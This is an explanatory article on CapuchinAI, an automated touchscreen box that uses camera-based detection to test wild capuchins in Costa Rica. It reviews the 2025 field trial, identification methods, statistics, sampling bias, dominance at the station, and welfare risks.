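Rough treatment is the best-documented danger to the box, which withstood it. Capuchins climbed on it, slapped it and tried to break it open. Coatis, raccoon relatives notorious for getting into containers and houses, tinkered with it too. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, Sánchez Vargas recalls that one monkey bit at the place where the banana came out and slapped the box from above, but never thought to touch the screen. The hardware worked, but the design failed for that monkey because the smell of food drew its attention to the wrong part of the box.

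Accidental touches could earn a reward, and the first monkey to get a slice hit the screen while slapping and prodding the apparatus. Some monkeys explored the box with their lips and learned to kiss the screen. This works when the target is a blue square, because a kiss counts as much as a tap. Kissing could cause problems in a test with two shapes, because a monkey with its face against the screen can't see both of them well, and the webcam may not capture much of the monkey.

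The other failures below are inferences from the design. The published accounts don't report them.

**Missed capuchins.** If the detector misses a monkey, the screen stays off and touching it brings no food. This would mislead a monkey that has just begun to connect the screen with food. The detector is most likely to miss animals that move fast and close to the camera, as capuchins do at the box. Ranjan and colleagues' models did slightly worse on live salmon than on dead ones, although they were trained on more examples of live fish. The researchers attributed this to motion blur and to fish swimming so close to the camera that only part of the body was visible.

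If the detector mistook a coati or a moving branch for a capuchin, the station would waste battery and storage. A coati might also earn some banana, and the station would log its touches along with the monkeys'.

Emory University mentions "late adopters" that hung back and watched others use the box, so the camera must sometimes have had several monkeys in view. The detector can find them all, but it can't determine which one touched the screen. The log also doesn't show which one ate the banana, so if a low-ranking monkey touches the screen and a stronger one grabs the slice, the record looks like a normal rewarded trial.

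The dispenser could run out of fruit, or it could jam, because dried fruit is sticky and the slices vary in shape. Descriptions of the station mention a signal to the motor but no sensor to confirm that a slice has fallen. Without such a sensor, the program would log a reward even when no slice fell. If the monkey then gave up, researchers might conclude that it had lost interest or forgotten the rule.

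The sealant and rubber strips are meant to keep water out, but the trial took place outside Taboga's dry season and the accounts don't describe how the box fared in a downpour. Water on a touchscreen can register as a touch or prevent one. Sealing the box also makes it harder to keep cool. When Ranjan and colleagues first ran their models on a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan, the processor passed 80°C and automatically slowed down within minutes. They fixed this with a fan and a metal heatsink, but a fan needs openings that can let in rain and insects. Because heat slows the processor, the detector would tend to be slowest on Taboga's hot afternoons. Running the model only a few times a minute until something moves would produce less heat but could miss brief visits.

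A person nearby can deal with most of these problems by clearing a jam or noting which monkey took the food. The abstract of *CapuchinAI 1.0* lists testing "without researcher intervention" among the things the system makes possible. A single trial does run this way, since nobody has to hand over the banana, but a full day of testing in the forest doesn't yet. The team waited close by in 2025, and Benítez told The New York Times that she didn't yet want the stations to be "fully remote".

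### Identifying monkeys by a chip in the arm

Captive research centres worked out years ago how to identify which animal is at the screen, mostly with RFID tags, small chips that are read by radio. *Social hierarchy influences monkeys' risky decisions* (Chaix-Eichel, Guerillon and colleagues, 2026) used these tags with Tonkean macaques at the University of Strasbourg's primate centre. Mesh tunnels connect the macaques' wooded park of 3,788 square metres to a wooden shelter with four touchscreen stations called MALT (Machines for Automated Learning and Testing).

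Each monkey has a chip in each forearm, so the station can identify it whichever hand it uses. Staff inject the chips under anaesthesia during the annual veterinary check. When a station detects a chip, it resumes that monkey's session and rewards correct answers with diluted syrup. The session stays open for 30 seconds after the last touch or chip reading. If another monkey tries to take over during that time, the software logs a displacement and records the winner and loser. The researchers use these events to calculate each animal's rank.

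MALT's stations run day and night, apart from two-hour breaks for cleaning and refilling at least twice a week. Between February 2020 and June 2023, they recorded almost 1.4 million usable trials from 18 macaques, or about 77,000 per monkey. CapuchinAI operates on a much smaller scale, but MALT shows how much data a reliable automatic system can collect if the animals can visit it whenever they like.

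An RFID chip has to come close to an antenna, and RFID works so well in captivity partly because the buildings limit where the monkeys can put their arms. At the rhesus monkey stations in *Influences of demographic, seasonal, and social factors on automated touchscreen computer use*, the animals reach the screen through a hole five centimetres across, with the antenna around it. The baboon booths in *Other better versus self better in baboons* have two hand ports of 8 by 5 centimetres, each with its own antenna. Only the arm of the monkey doing the task can be in the opening.

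To chip the monkeys at Taboga, the researchers would have to catch and anaesthetise each one they wanted to test. The Strasbourg macaques get their chips during a routine annual check-up, which wild capuchins don't have. Capture could injure the capuchins and undo years of habituation to people. The team would have to repeat it for each new infant and each male that joined a group. They would also have to redesign the box so that the monkeys reached through a port, which would prevent them from kissing the screen and might put off cautious animals.

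In return, the chips would identify closely related females as easily as any other pair and would work in poor light. A monkey without a chip would produce no reading, whereas a face-recognition model may misidentify an unfamiliar monkey as one it was trained on. These advantages make chips a very good choice for a small captive group, but having to capture 100 wild monkeys is a strong reason to accept a less accurate method.

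### Identifying monkeys by a photo at each touch

Face recognition had also been combined with touchscreen testing before CapuchinAI. *Mymou* (Butler and Kennerley, 2018) describes a system for laboratory monkeys that runs on an ordinary Android tablet in a plastic holder on the side of the cage. The parts cost £385, mostly for the tablet and its holder, excluding the pump that delivers the juice. CapuchinAI's makers also describe their station as low-cost, though Emory University gives no price.

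Two male rhesus macaques used Mymou in 182 sessions over ten months, together completing an average of 1,239 trials per session on increasingly difficult tasks. They had good reason to keep working, since they got most of their fluid from the device for much of that time. The experimenter had also introduced them to it over five days, spending ten minutes a day holding the tablet and giving them food for pressing the screen. The wild capuchins had to find out for themselves what the screen did, and could get food elsewhere.

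Mymou identifies a monkey only after it touches the screen. The tablet takes a photograph in about 204 milliseconds, converts it into a list of numbers in 8 milliseconds and runs the list through a neural network in 73 milliseconds. The whole process takes less than a third of a second, and the tablet can then load that monkey's task.

The network receives a grey image of 80 by 82 pixels, passes it through 20 artificial neurons and produces one output per monkey. It has only about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 6.2 million in the "tiny" version of YOLOv7. It can be this small because the cage and the holder keep the face of any monkey touching the screen in the middle of the picture, so the software doesn't need to search for it.

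The network told the two macaques apart with 98.89% accuracy. That is higher than CapuchinAI's accuracy for six monkeys, but the task was easier, since guessing between two would be right half the time. The software also shuffled photographs from the same 13 days before dividing them into training and test sets, so data leakage may have raised the score. With four macaques, Butler and Kennerley got 98.99% accuracy using 240 training images of each animal, and 93.75% using 40. The second result is encouraging for Taboga, where less frequent visitors will have few clips, though telling apart four centred faces is far easier than telling apart 100 monkeys in a forest.

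A forest version of Mymou would need either something to keep the monkey's head in roughly the same place, such as a viewing hole, or a detector like YOLO to find the face first. It would also need to work in changing sunlight and reject unfamiliar monkeys, because Mymou's network has outputs only for the monkeys it was trained to recognize. Power would be less of a problem, as the tablet used only about half its battery in ten hours. Mymou can't detect an empty juice reservoir, but Butler and Kennerley suggest adding scales or an infrared beam. A beam across CapuchinAI's food chute could also confirm that a slice had dropped.

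The most useful idea for CapuchinAI may be to wait to identify a monkey until it touches a start button on the screen. A small detector could watch for capuchins all day, and the Raspberry Pi could run the heavier individual-recognition model only at that moment. This would save power and reduce the risk of crediting one monkey with another's touch. It would work least well for the monkeys that kiss the screen, since their faces would be pressed against the glass when the camera took the picture.

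## What happened in the 2025 field trial

In the summer of 2025, the team took the box to Taboga to test whether wild capuchins would approach it and discover that touching the screen brought food. They presented it to two habituated groups over two weeks and gave every monkey that came the same task, the blue square. The account below is based on the abstract of *CapuchinAI 1.0* and the researchers' published descriptions of the trial.

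The researchers fixed the box to a platform, filled the dispenser and waited nearby. The reward was dried forest banana, which the capuchins already eat at Taboga, according to the Leakey Foundation, so a familiar smell could draw them in and they didn't have to get used to a new food as well as a new box. None of the accounts mentions anyone showing the monkeys what to do.

### Two days without a visitor

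No capuchin came on the first two days, and Sánchez Vargas began to worry that he would have to start again with something else. The monkeys may have been in another part of the forest, or they may have seen the box and kept away, in which case habituation took longer than the later visits suggest. The project's GPS tracks might show which, if observers were following the two groups on those days.

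On the third day a male arrived and got the first slice of banana, but accounts differ on who he was. Emory University names him Trompudo ("big snout") and describes a large male who climbed onto the box, slapped the back of it and finally slapped the screen. *In This Costa Rican Forest, Monkeys Come Face-to-Face With A.I* (Anthes, 2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, names him Papi and describes an alpha male who poked and prodded the device until his fingers landed on the screen. These are probably two versions of the same visit, since in both the monkey hits the screen by accident and then learns what it does. He may have two names, or someone may have mixed up two early visitors. The monkey's identity doesn't affect the counts, but it would matter to researchers studying whether high-ranking males are the first to try new things.

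Other monkeys then began to come, and Sánchez Vargas says their enthusiasm surprised even him. Some quickly learned what the screen did by touching it with their hands or mouths, while others needed more time. Those that started later watched other monkeys use the box before trying it. The male that bit at the food outlet never tried touching the screen.

Sixteen monkeys interacted with the box. Ten learned to trigger the reward, and eight formed a lasting association between the screen and the food.

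### What the monkeys learned

The trial demonstrated a simpler kind of learning than most laboratory tests do. Any touch of the blue square brought food, so the trial shows only that monkeys learned to touch the screen for food. It doesn't show that they could choose between two stimuli, or that the blue square mattered to them, since they might have done just as well with a yellow circle or a blank white screen.

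The first successful touch is also weak evidence of learning. A 15-inch screen covers much of the front of a 20-inch box, so a monkey that slaps the box all over will probably hit the screen eventually. Evidence of learning has to come from the monkey's behavior after that touch.

The banana dropped into a tray below the screen, so a monkey that had learned only where food appears would have concentrated on the tray, much as the male that bit the outlet did. Monkeys that kept touching the screen acted as if touching it produced food in the tray, which is a simple but real association.

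The first male put his hand back on the screen as soon as he had eaten. "It was almost like you could see him realizing," Sánchez Vargas told Emory. The monkey may have had a sudden insight, or he may have repeated what he was doing just before food appeared, as animals tend to do. A second touch straight after the first slice would look the same either way. Repetition is the simpler explanation, and it fits the kissing quite well, because the monkeys that had explored with their lips kept using them even though a hand would have worked too.

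It is similarly unclear what the late adopters learned from the others. They may have learned that touching the screen produces banana, or only that the box was safe, and then discovered the screen for themselves. Barrett's experiment with Panama fruit showed that young capuchins do learn from watching, so the first explanation is plausible. The researchers could check it by counting in the video how many times each monkey slapped or bit other parts of the box before first touching the screen. Monkeys that had learned to touch the screen by watching should have made fewer of these attempts.

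The team's definition of retaining the association is less clear. The abstract reports "robust" associations in eight monkeys but gives no criterion, such as touching the screen promptly on a later day. The Star reports more cautiously that "at least eight" seemed to retain what they had learned. Nautilus takes the result to mean that these monkeys kept coming back for more. The other two successful monkeys may have forgotten what to do, left before anyone could test their memory, or stayed away because a stronger monkey was at the box.

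The trial was also too short to test long-term memory, such as whether a capuchin would remember the screen after a season without it. If the first visitor came on day three of 14, researchers could have tested his memory of the task over 11 days at most, and they had even less time with monkeys that started later.

The team also describes habituation and learning as rapid in the abstract. That seems fair, since ten monkeys learned to work an unfamiliar machine in under two weeks without human training. Pokorny and de Waal's laboratory capuchins had a much harder task, so the nine months they needed are not a fair comparison.

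The monkeys' earlier experience may have helped too. The footage used to train the individual-recognition model shows six capuchins at testing platforms in the same reserve, so at least some Taboga monkeys already knew that researchers' platforms were worth investigating. The popular accounts don't give the number of the 16 that had used one. Capuchins at a site without such platforms might take much longer to approach the box, even if they were just as used to people.

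### How little 16 monkeys can settle

Eight or ten monkeys are enough to show that wild capuchins can learn to use the screen, but far too few to estimate what proportion would.

Ten out of 16 is 62.5%. Statisticians express the uncertainty in such a figure as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true proportion in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. The Wilson interval is a version that works fairly well for small samples. For an observed proportion p in a sample of n animals, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

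[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.625 and n = 16, this gives 0.601 ± 0.214, or about 39% to 82%. The result is therefore compatible with a population in which well under half of the monkeys would learn the task and with one in which four out of five would. The other proportions are just as uncertain:

| Result | Proportion | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to trigger the reward, out of all visitors | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 39% to 82% |
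| Kept the association, out of all visitors | 8 of 16 (50%) | 28% to 72% |
| Kept the association, out of those that learned | 8 of 10 (80%) | 49% to 94% |

Testing more monkeys would narrow the interval, but slowly. If 50 out of 80 monkeys had learned, which is the same proportion, the interval would still run from 52% to 72%. Eighty is about as many monkeys as the project's three main study groups have had combined.

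Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula requires a random sample and the 16 monkeys selected themselves. Bold or hungry animals were probably more likely to come, and they may also have been more likely to persist until they touched the screen. The formula also requires that one monkey's success have no effect on another's, but the late adopters watched others before they tried. The first male's success may therefore have led to several more, and without it the final count might have been much lower.

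On the other hand, the trial may underestimate what the visitors could do. A monkey that first approached on the last day had far less chance to learn than one that came on day three, and a low-ranking monkey might have been chased off after a few seconds. Some of the six that didn't learn might have succeeded with another week. The researchers could allow for this by reporting how long each monkey spent at the box before it first succeeded or gave up.

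Comparisons within the 16 are weaker still. If, for example, eight were male and eight female, and sex had no effect on which ten learned, a split at least as uneven as six of one sex and four of the other (75% against 50%) would occur about 61% of the time. A split at least as uneven as seven against three would occur about 12% of the time. Only the most extreme split possible, eight against two, would meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

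The same applies to the fast and slow learners that Sánchez Vargas describes. The monkeys clearly behaved differently, but two weeks with one task can't show whether a fast learner was cleverer, hungrier, bolder or just luckier on its first attempt. The trial had only one task, so it could not have achieved "mapping individual differences across tasks", which the Emory release and the Leakey Foundation both credit to the system.

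### The abstract's claims against the trial

In the abstract, the team lists four things that CapuchinAI makes possible. The trial supports some of them better than others.

| What CapuchinAI is meant to allow | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|
| Individualised testing without a researcher stepping in | The box ran each trial automatically, but gave every monkey the same task. Researchers waited nearby. |
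| Standard trials that can be repeated across individuals and sessions | Every monkey saw the same blue square and could earn the same kind of reward, over several sessions. |
| Use across many groups and sites | The team tested a prototype with two groups in one reserve. |
| Parallel records of behaviour, identity and performance | The box recorded video and touches, but not which monkey was at the screen. |

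The second claim has the best support, at least for what happened on the screen. One monkey may still have had the box to itself for ten minutes while another used it with a rival close by.

Nobody has yet reported results from a second site, so the third claim remains a hope, though a reasonable one. At another site, the monkeys might be warier, the observers might know them less well, and a replacement motor might be a day's drive away.

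The fourth claim will hold once a station can reliably identify the monkey at the screen. For now, adding the names by hand produces the same kind of record, but it takes much of the labour that the system is supposed to save.

The first claim differs most from what happened. The tasks were not individualised, and the team isn't trying to remove people from the site yet. Benítez told The New York Times "maybe ask me in 10 years" about running the stations without human oversight. That caution is sensible because the device attracts competing monkeys and inquisitive coatis, but readers of the abstract could easily expect something closer to a machine that researchers can leave in the forest and collect later.

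The Tico Times describes the trial's purpose more accurately than the abstract does. It presents the trial mainly as a test of whether wild monkeys would approach the device, use the touchscreen and connect it with food, and by that standard the trial succeeded.

The press coverage includes no assessment from scientists outside the team. The Tico Times, Nautilus and The Star quote only the researchers or no one. Teletica's *Una pantalla azul en medio de la selva* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report carried by the Costa Rican broadcaster, discusses the system's limits, but its source for them is Sánchez Vargas. A specialist in animal learning might have asked what counted as "retained", or how the six unsuccessful monkeys differed from the other ten.

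## Which monkeys take part, and what the box does to the group

CapuchinAI can only test the monkeys that choose to come to it. Sixteen came in 2025, and they may have been bolder, hungrier, younger or higher in rank than the monkeys that stayed away.

How much this matters depends on whether the traits that bring a monkey to the screen also affect how well it does there. Imagine a group of 40 monkeys. Twenty are bold and need 20 attempts on average to learn a task, and 20 are shy and need 40. The true average is 30 attempts. If 12 bold monkeys and four shy ones turn up, the researchers will measure an average of 25 and overestimate how fast the group learns. If bold and shy monkeys learned equally fast, the uneven turnout wouldn't distort the average.

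A study of zoo capuchins suggests that voluntary testing may favour certain personalities. In *Taking personality selection bias seriously in animal cognition research*, Morton, Lee and Buchanan-Smith (2013) trained 18 brown capuchins for two experiments, rewarding them with food and letting them choose whether to join in. Monkeys that scored high on "Openness" (roughly, curiosity and activity) took part more. Monkeys that scored high on "Assertiveness" did worse on the tasks, perhaps because they favoured speed over accuracy or were busy with their social lives. So the monkeys that both took part regularly and did well were not typical of the 18.

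Many zoo capuchins don't take part. *The use of individual, social, and animated cue information by capuchin monkeys* reports on 35 capuchins at Edinburgh Zoo that already knew how to enter research cubicles. Seventeen took part in the task, four came too rarely to get past touchscreen training, and 14 never came.

Other studies suggest that reluctant animals may score much like keen ones. In *Does opportunistic testing bias cognitive performance in primates?*, Schubiger, Kissling and Burkart (2019) gave up to six tests to 27 marmosets and eight squirrel monkeys and let each animal take as long as it needed. Animals that finished late did no better or worse than those that finished on schedule. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* mentions earlier work on pheasants in which traits unrelated to thinking affected which birds took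 part but not how they performed.

In *Does trappability and self-selection influence cognitive performance?* (2022), Ashton, Thornton and colleagues found the same in wild Australian magpies. They made 285 attempts to test 110 birds on a colour-learning task, and the birds completed 240 of them. Age, sex and group size didn't predict which birds would join in. Birds that had once walked into a ringing trap learned no faster than birds that hadn't. But the researchers never tested about 15% of the population, and they took the task to each bird when the bird was more than 10 metres from the others. Schubiger and colleagues also tested their monkeys alone. A capuchin at the box has the rest of its group around it, so these results are little help in judging the effects of competition.

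White-faced capuchins can be very willing to take part if they have enough time. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* (Barrett, McElreath and Perry, 2017) describes an experiment in which 23 of the 25 monkeys in a group tried to open Panama fruits and 21 succeeded at least once. The experiment took 75 days of testing and used a food that capuchins elsewhere in the area already eat. Two weeks with a wooden box gives monkeys much less time and a less natural task.

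### A touchscreen for wild vervets

The best evidence on who uses a touchscreen in the wild comes from vervets, African monkeys that live in groups with a clear hierarchy. In *Lab cognition going wild*, Harrison, Mohr and van de Waal offered a portable touchscreen to 178 wild vervets in four groups on a South African game reserve, and to 62 more at a sanctuary. The wild groups had access to it about twice a week between May 2019 and January 2022, with some long gaps during the pandemic.

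A researcher carried the screen to the monkeys, attached it to a tree and stood at least five metres away. The computer recorded each touch and released soaked corn kernels for correct ones, but it couldn't identify the monkey, so the researcher entered its identity by hand. Everyone who entered identities had first passed a test that required them to identify every monkey in the group repeatedly and accurately.

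Training had three steps:

1. The screen showed a blue square on a white background, and a touch anywhere earned corn.
2. The picture stayed the same, but only touches on the square earned corn.
3. The square moved to a new position after each correct touch, and again only the square paid.

CapuchinAI's task in 2025 was equivalent to the first step. To pass the second or third step, a vervet had to get nine touches right in a set of ten, eight in each of two consecutive sets, or seven in each of three. Each monkey could make 30 touches per session before the screen went black.

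The sanctuary monkeys were much more likely to take part. Harrison and colleagues estimated the difference with a logistic model, which predicts the odds of an event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log[p / (1 − p)] = −4.05 + 1.96S + 0.48D

Here p is the chance that a typical monkey takes part in a given session. S is 1 for a sanctuary monkey and 0 for a wild one, and D is the session's length in standard deviations from the average. In a session of average length, p is about 1.7% for a wild monkey and 11% for a sanctuary monkey. The coefficient of 1.96 means that a sanctuary monkey's odds of taking part were e^1.96, or about seven, times a wild monkey's. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about two to 24, so sanctuary monkeys were clearly more likely to take part, but how much more is uncertain.

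Harrison and colleagues had predicted this gap because sanctuary monkeys don't have to find food or watch for predators. But most of the wild groups were also larger than the sanctuary groups, so the wild monkeys faced more competition for the screen. The study can't separate the two explanations.

Among the wild vervets, the effect of age depended on sex. The table converts the model's coefficients into odds, with young females as the baseline.

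| Wild vervets | Sum of coefficients | Odds of taking part in a session, relative to young females |
|---|---|---|
| Young females | 0 | 1 |
| Adult females | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Young males | 1.58 | 4.9 |
| Adult males | 0.77 + 1.58 − 3.42 = −1.07 | 0.34 |

Young males had about 14 times the odds of taking part that adult males had. Most of this difference would not have shown up in an analysis of age alone or sex alone.

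The classes differed mainly in how often their members came. In the second and third steps, 86 of the 178 wild vervets used the screen at least once, including between 43% and 48% of each of the four classes. A long study can therefore collect some data from every class, but a single session will mostly attract the monkeys that come often. Vervets were also more likely to take part again if they had earned more corn on their last visit.

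The adult female vervets may have come so often because females in this population often outrank males. The same pattern should not be expected at Taboga, where the first capuchin to get banana from the box was a large male.

Fifteen wild vervets and eight sanctuary vervets passed the third step and entered the comparison of learning speed. The two groups needed similar numbers of attempts, which suggests that wild monkeys can learn a simple screen task about as well as sanctuary monkeys, which have more free time. But 23 animals are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, and the 15 wild ones were only 8% of the monkeys the researchers set out to test.

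Even fewer monkeys passed the harder tests. Mohr (2023), in a doctoral thesis also called *Lab cognition going wild*, then offered a matching test to three of the wild groups, which had 100 members. Seven monkeys passed it, and three of those passed the next test. Some of the others had left, because male vervets, like male capuchins, change groups when they mature.

### The "first scalable" method

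Emory University describes the paper as a plan for "the first scalable, systematic way" to test how wild primates think and to track their abilities over time. The Leakey Foundation makes nearly the same claim without the word "first". The abstract of *CapuchinAI 1.0* calls the framework novel and its deployment scalable, but doesn't say the framework is the first of its kind either.

The vervet study had its own "first". The British Ecological Society's *Touchscreen device proves useful for studying wild primates* (2023) announced that touchscreens had been proven effective with wild primates for the first time. So far, that study is also much the larger of the two:

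| | Vervet touchscreen | CapuchinAI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild groups | 4 | 2 |
| Wild monkeys that used it | 86 in the second and third steps | 16 |
| Period | Over two and a half years | Two weeks |
| Hardest task | Two-choice tests | Any touch of a full-screen square |
| What started the task | A researcher | The capuchin detector |
| Who identified the monkeys | A researcher on the spot | People, on the spot or from video |

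The main argument for CapuchinAI is that it would save labour. The vervet equipment weighed about 15 kilograms, and Mohr and the field assistants carried it on their backs across rivers and hills. Its Wi-Fi reached only about ten metres, so somebody who knew every monkey had to stay close. A station that recognised the monkeys itself would need far less of this work, and one team could run several at once. Harrison and colleagues recommended automatic face recognition for this reason.

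CapuchinAI is a serious attempt at that step, and it may well be the first to combine face recognition and touchscreen testing for wild primates. But "first scalable" describes what the team hopes the design will do, because the box used in the forest couldn't identify individuals, and nobody has yet run several stations or tested a whole population with them.

### When one monkey holds the screen

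A box with one screen and one food tray is easy for a strong monkey to control. In the study *Male resource defense mating system in primates?* (2018), Tiddi, Heistermann and colleagues fed bananas to two wild groups of black capuchins in Argentina. They put the fruit either on one platform about a metre square or on three platforms 15 to 20 metres apart. Earlier research at the site had shown that the alpha male could keep a single platform to himself but could not control several more than ten metres apart.

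Black capuchins belong to a different genus from white-faced capuchins, which may be more relaxed about food. Tiddi and colleagues mention that alpha males seem less able to control food among white-fronted capuchins, which are in the same genus as the monkeys at Taboga. Barrett and colleagues describe white-faced capuchins as tolerant of others feeding nearby. Even so, Emory University expects a dominant capuchin might try to take over the platform.

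The vervets that got to use the screen were often relatives. In one group, two sisters took over the screen after their dominant mother kept away from it, and left their younger brother few chances to use it. In another, the alpha female disappeared and her two daughters competed for her place. The younger, Ginqika, won and monopolised the screen for the rest of the study. She was one of the three wild monkeys that passed the final test. Two brothers from a low-ranking family managed to use that group's screen by approaching it together.

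Ginqika had far more practice than most of her group. A study that measured only who learned first would probably have rated her as exceptionally clever, and she may have been, but practice alone can make one monkey learn sooner than another. Suppose two equally good learners each need 60 touches to learn a task. One makes 30 touches in every session, while the other is chased away after five each time. At two sessions a week, the first will learn in one week and the second in six.

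Harrison and colleagues removed this difference by counting attempts instead of days. But a monkey may still know the answer and not give it. *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups* describes an experiment with a colony of 55 rhesus monkeys that had learned to separate on command into high-ranking and low-ranking families. The researchers gave them problems in which colours showed where to find food. The high-ranking monkeys did well whether the colony was together or apart, but the low-ranking monkeys did well only when the two groups were apart, whichever arrangement came first. The low-ranking monkeys had learned the colours but didn't use that knowledge in front of the high-ranking ones. Aggression was rare, so they were probably holding back by choice.

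The same could easily happen at the box. A low-ranking capuchin has little reason to touch the screen if a stronger monkey will take the banana, and researchers who saw only its touches might conclude that it hadn't learned the task.

Group testing doesn't always distort scores this badly. Gazes, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Automated cognitive testing of monkeys in social groups*, got results comparable to those from individual laboratory testing. Latchem (2025) reports that research on whether rank affects learning ability itself is scarce and has produced mixed results. The CapuchinAI team could check for this distortion by recording which monkeys are nearby during each trial, then comparing a monkey's scores with and without a higher-ranking monkey present. If the scores rise whenever the higher-ranking monkey leaves, the low scores don't reflect ability.

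### Learning from the monkey in front

The "late adopters" at Taboga watched others use the box before they tried it, so their scores are hard to compare with those of the first visitors. A monkey that has seen a touch release a slice of banana 50 times may succeed on its first attempt, while a first visitor had to try slapping and biting all over the box. The late adopter would look like the better learner if the researchers counted attempts, but the first visitor would if they counted days from the box's arrival.

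White-faced capuchins are good at learning by watching each other. Barrett and colleagues recorded seven techniques for opening Panama fruit, which differed in speed and success rate, and noted which monkeys watched each attempt. They compared statistical models of how each monkey chose its technique. In the models that fitted best, monkeys copied whichever technique yielded food fastest, and copied older animals more than younger ones. They found no sign that monkeys simply followed the majority. Young monkeys relied more than adults on what they saw others do, so comparing learning speed across ages could partly measure how much each age group copies.

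*Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* (Canteloup, Cera and colleagues, 2021) found that both rank and success influenced which vervet monkeys others learned from. If capuchins have a similar bias, a skill could spread quickly from a high-ranking monkey at the screen but hardly at all from an equally skilled low-ranking one.

Capuchins normally learn partly by copying, and a field station is a good place to study this. Copying is a problem only when researchers want to measure what each monkey can work out alone. The webcam can help if it records the monkeys watching as well as the one at the screen, though it will miss any behind the box or up a tree. Once the station can recognise individuals, the team could also reward different monkeys for touching different shapes. A monkey that copied its neighbour would then choose the wrong shape, so the team could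 tell copying from learning by the monkey's own results.

### Reward caps and switching tests

The team has two main remedies for one monkey monopolising the station. Emory University describes a limit on how many rewards a monkey can get in a session, so that a dominant animal has less reason to stay. The station is also meant to switch tests when a different monkey steps up, so that several can work in one session without taking over each other's tasks.

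Both depend on recognizing individual monkeys. The 2025 capuchin detector couldn't have counted each monkey's rewards separately. A cap on total rewards per session would have been possible, but one monkey could then have used up everyone's share.

Recognition errors would also weaken the cap. The station is supposed to give an unfamiliar monkey the simplest task, where any touch brings food. If the model failed to recognise a dominant male that had reached his limit, the station could treat him as unfamiliar and start feeding him again. If the model mistook him for a subordinate female, his rewards would count towards her limit, and the screen might be closed when she tried to use it.

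Even perfect recognition would not make a monkey leave. In the vervet study, a human observer identified each animal, and the researchers capped touches at 30 in training and choices at ten in the later tests, but Ginqika still monopolised the screen. At the sanctuary, one adult female drove most of the others away, and offering her corn on the far side of the enclosure didn't solve the problem. A monkey may lose interest once it is full, but one that guards the box out of habit or rivalry may stay.

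Harrison and colleagues warn that automation alone "would not prevent monopolisation" and might produce more data without getting many more monkeys to take part. In their study, fairly similar numbers of wild monkeys used the screen per session in small and large groups. This suggests that having only one screen often limited participation, so a group of 60 may need more than one.

Several stations would probably help more than a stricter cap. Judging by the platforms in Argentina, placing them more than ten metres apart would stop one monkey from defending them all. *Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition*, a study of wild vervets feeding from several platforms, found conditions in which high- and low-ranking monkeys got equivalent amounts of food. It therefore helps that CapuchinAI is cheap to build, provided the team can also find enough people to watch the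 boxes.

Another option is to teach each monkey a pattern that appears when its turn comes, and to block the screen for everyone else. Harrison and colleagues suggest this partly to balance the sample, and researchers have used a similar method with feeding boxes for wild vervets. It could give a shy young female as many trials as her brother, but she would still have to reach the screen, and a two-week visit would be too short for the training.

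None of these methods can produce a score for a monkey that never visits the box. The team can at least compare the visitors with the rest of the group, since its observers already record the monkeys' age, sex and rank. Readers should know if, for example, adult females make up a third of a group but provide only a tenth of the scores.

### Food and quarrels

According to the Leakey Foundation, the team gave the monkeys dried forest banana in quantities small enough not to alter their movements. The monkeys already eat this food, so the choice fits Mohr's advice to use familiar, low-calorie treats that don't disrupt the animals' routine. The precaution is sensible, but the Leakey Foundation doesn't give the amounts or compare the monkeys' routes to show whether it worked. The project already collects GPS tracks, so the researchers could compare days with and without the box.

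The rations in the Argentine experiment were much larger. Each group could get up to 36 bananas a day, roughly half its energy needs, during a winter when fruit was scarce. Both groups typically visited all three of their feeding sites every day, starting soon after they woke up. When all the food at a site was on one platform, the groups made fewer visits, probably because the alpha male was soon full and less inclined to lead the others to the next site. Feeding one influential animal may therefore change where the whole group goes.

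A few slices of banana should have a much weaker effect. Still, ten monkeys learned that the box produces food, and the vervets came back more readily after a good session. Long-term testing requires longer and more frequent sessions, which will increase the risk of drawing monkeys to one spot.

Food in one place can also cause fights. Tiddi and colleagues saw higher rates of aggression at their platforms than at natural food sources. The capuchins at Taboga slapped and bit the box, but the published accounts of the trial don't cover whether they fought each other over it. Counting threats and chases at the box and at a fruiting tree would show whether the station makes life harder for low-ranking monkeys. The researchers should also be careful about putting a station where two groups' ranges overlap, since groups at Taboga already meet often and sometimes fight.

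### Infection and getting used to people

Some of the capuchins operate the screen by kissing it, so one monkey's saliva may be on the glass when the next arrives. People also handle the box and fill it with food, and diseases can pass between humans and wild animals in both directions. During the coronavirus pandemic, Mohr's team disinfected the vervets' touchscreen after every session.

Cleaning the screen once a session protects the next day's visitors, but not monkeys that use it later in the same session. Sharing the screen may add little to the risk of infection within a group, because the monkeys already groom each other and feed side by side. Carrying a dirty box from one group to another is probably more dangerous, but it is easy to prevent. Mohr argues that remote testing would lower the risk of infection from people by reducing contact between the animals and researchers.

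The association between people and food is harder to undo. Harrison and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous in some species, and Mohr adds that it could put nearby residents at risk as well as researchers. They were less concerned about their own vervets, which don't live close to humans. Taboga's capuchins live in a small forest surrounded by farmland, where a monkey that expects food from people or their equipment is more likely to come into conflict with people. The two groups in the trial were already used to researchers before the box added a reward.

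Automation could weaken the monkeys' association between people and banana by letting the researchers stay out of sight. At present the researchers have good reasons to wait near the box, so the monkeys still encounter people and banana together. Harrison and colleagues also advise against assuming that touchscreens suit every species. They think screens and other artificial tasks may not be appropriate for endangered animals whose natural behaviour needs careful protection.

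Testing monkeys in the wild has benefits as well as these risks. The monkeys stay in their own forest with their own group, can leave whenever they like, and don't have to be captured. Erica van de Waal's team describes using touchscreens in the wild partly as a way to reduce the need for captive animals.

The CapuchinAI team seems to take the risks seriously. Sánchez Vargas says it was important for the technology to be "ecologically friendly". Benítez told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that she doesn't want entering the forest to be "like walking into a casino", and she has no plans to leave touchscreens there permanently.

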